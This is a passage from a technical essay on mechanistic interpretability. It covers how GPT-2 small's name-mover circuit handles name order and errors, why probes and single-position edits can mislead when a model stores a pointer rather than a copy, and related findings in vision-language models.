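The original account also doesn't predict how the model chooses between two repeated names. Order seems to matter, since the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when the receiver came first and 1.20 when the giver did. Previous Token Head 2.2 attended about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, and the researchers suspect it helps make the choice. But these texts aren't a clean test of the place code, because they also change the repetition that the circuit uses to compute its signal.

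### Same heads, different signals

Franco and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they compared sentences that differ in name order or wording. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits were grouped mostly by wording.

Many signals in GPT-2 small were the same whether the receiver came first or second, but those entering the queries of Name Mover Head 9.9 pointed in partly opposite directions. When the receiver came second, the matching feature's automatic label was "second item in a parallel pair", while the labels for the other order described more general sentence structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that the head uses two different mechanisms, but the opposite directions would also fit Kissane and colleagues' finding of a single address whose match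 changes sign. The automatic labels aren't enough to decide between these explanations, since Franco and colleagues treat them as only suggestive. Either way, a diagram that lists only the heads would look the same for both orders.

New content can change the signals too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the fewer than 1% of sentences in which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The original circuit gave the same answer as the model in 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. After the researchers restored 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the circuit, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new set of sentences, up from 14.2%.

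The new set contained 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. Zhang and colleagues transferred individual changes from the extended circuit to the original one. Changing what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the queries of the name-copying heads alone reproduced 120 of the errors. Changing only the keys at the receiver's name reproduced 35. A diagram that didn't label queries and keys would merge these two causes.

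Many of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the restored heads received information about "snack" instead of, for example, "bone", the right answer returned in 107 of the 137 cases. In 68 of these, it did not return if the S-Inhibition Heads' output was held fixed. An irrelevant word can therefore alter the signal that steers attention, contrary to the first step of the argument. The experiment doesn't show whether the word affects the position signal or the token signal. For most sentences the effect is too small to change the answer, so the argument usually holds.

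### Content that is absent from a token

Suppose a probe can't read "Mary" from the vector at the final "to" in a middle layer. The model may still use "Mary" at that token, because the vector may hold a pointer that a later head at the same token uses to fetch the name. The probe result supports a claim about what the vector contains at that layer, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses "Mary" in later computation at that token.

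In the toy pointing model, the fourth position holds p_2 after head A has run. If the letters K, R and T are in random order, p_2 contains no information about which letter is in cell 2. The best possible probe for the letter is therefore right a third of the time, even though the model always outputs the right letter.

A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction. If R is in cell 2 in 80% of the texts, a probe can learn to output "R" whenever the vector contains p_2. It will be right in 80% of the texts with cell 2 marked, although the vector contains no letter. To avoid this, an experimenter has to vary items and places independently, both when training the probe and when testing it.

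Edits at a single position have similar problems. Each edit below starts with R in cell 2, the marked cell, and is made after head A has run but before head B reads the cells.

| Edit | Copying model | Pointing model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any part along e(R) at the fourth position | no letter | R |
| Replace any p_2 at the fourth position with p_3 | R | T |
| Remove e(R) from cell 2 | R | no letter |

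The first edit does nothing in the pointing model because e(R) isn't at the fourth position yet. Someone trying to delete the letter there could probe the vector, not find the letter, and believe the edit had worked, but head B would still fetch the letter afterward. The third edit removes the letter from the pointing model but comes too late for the copying model. Showing that an edit has removed some content therefore requires testing the model's output as well as probing the edited vector.

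One could reply that these failures are rare in practice because models often send a copy alongside the pointer. Qwen3-VL-8B does this when it reads a letter from an image, so a probe at the right text tokens might find the letter even while the final token holds only a pointer. Other routes also seem to matter more in larger models. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports that the 2B model kept only 12.0% of its answers when the binding heads, which find the right panel, couldn't read the image at the shape word. The 8B model kept 84.9%, and the 32B model kept all of them.

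The reply makes the failure less likely, but it doesn't make the inference valid. Blocking a group of heads shows that the model has another route, but that route could be a copy or a second pointer carried by other heads. Even if the model copies the content to one token, a probe at a different token can still miss it. A second route also makes single edits less reliable, because deleting the copy or redirecting the pointer leaves the other route intact.
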